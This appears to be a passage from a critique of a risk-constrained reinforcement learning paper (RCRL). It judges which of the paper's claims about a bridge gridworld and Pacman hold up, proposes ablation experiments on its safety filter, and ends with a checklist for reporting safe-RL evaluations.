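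Brorholt and colleagues let the agent take a completely random, unfiltered action on 5 per cent of steps so that the filter would not trap it. This sensibly addresses the problem with Prior 1 when resets are possible, but in a one-life run it would bring back the danger the filter is meant to remove.

### Which conclusions hold

The check supports two of the paper's conclusions. First, on this bridge, RCRL with a suitable limit has far fewer failures than penalised Q-learning and learns to cross sooner, as long as "RCRL" means the complete method, including the view of nearby hazards. Second, a strict limit combined with an uninformative prior can leave an agent stuck, which the paper reports and explains.

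The finding about Priors 2 and 3 is believable for five actions but doesn't carry over to nine. An evaluator could test the explanation directly by counting the steps each agent spends next to an unsafe square, with both action sets and several slip rates.

Mitta and colleagues also expect similar improvements over other baselines, and nothing in the paper tests this. The experiment would give every agent the same Q-learner, the same two-step view and the same prior, and vary only the filter:

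- RCRL as published
- RCRL with C set to zero, which removes the margin for uncertainty
- the fixed rule of never aiming at a visible unsafe square
- an oracle filter with the true slip rates

Each method would make one-life runs in the same 150 worlds, with different bridges and slip rates, including some where the prior underestimates the danger. If RCRL did no better than the version without the margin, its treatment of uncertainty would have added nothing in these worlds. If the fixed rule did as well as both, being able to see nearby hazards would probably explain most of the improvement over Q-learning.

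Testing the claim that a longer view of risk helps in Pacman requires a fixed number of episodes and many more runs. It also requires a version with the two-step view and a stricter risk limit, because Mitta and colleagues suspect that the longer view may simply have acted as a stricter limit.

### A reporting checklist

| Step | What to report |
|---|---|
| Failure rule | The event that counts as a failure; what happens to the run afterwards; the planned length in steps; how time-outs count |
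| Attainability | The lowest failure probability any agent could reach, if it can be calculated; the warnings, safe actions and helpers available |
| Starting knowledge | For each agent: priors, models, hazard labels, data, pretrained policies, filters and state encoding; the failures it took to obtain each, real and simulated |
| Environments | The number of layouts; how common, severe and visible the hazards are; results with knowledge that underestimates the danger and knowledge that overestimates it |
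| Competitors | An agent with no safety mechanism; one that does as little as possible; one with the same starting knowledge and a simpler method |
| Safety | The step number of every failure in every run, from the first training step; the measures that suit the failure rule; the period that any risk limit covers |
| Reward | Online reward and final return; how failed runs count; reward at equal survival |
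| Tuning | Every setting tried; the trials and failures for each agent; which settings the evaluator chose after seeing results |
| Runs | The number of seeds; each run's result as well as the average; whether agents shared worlds; an upper bound on the failure rate if no run failed |
| Claims | For each conclusion, the comparison that supports it and any setting where the ranking changed |
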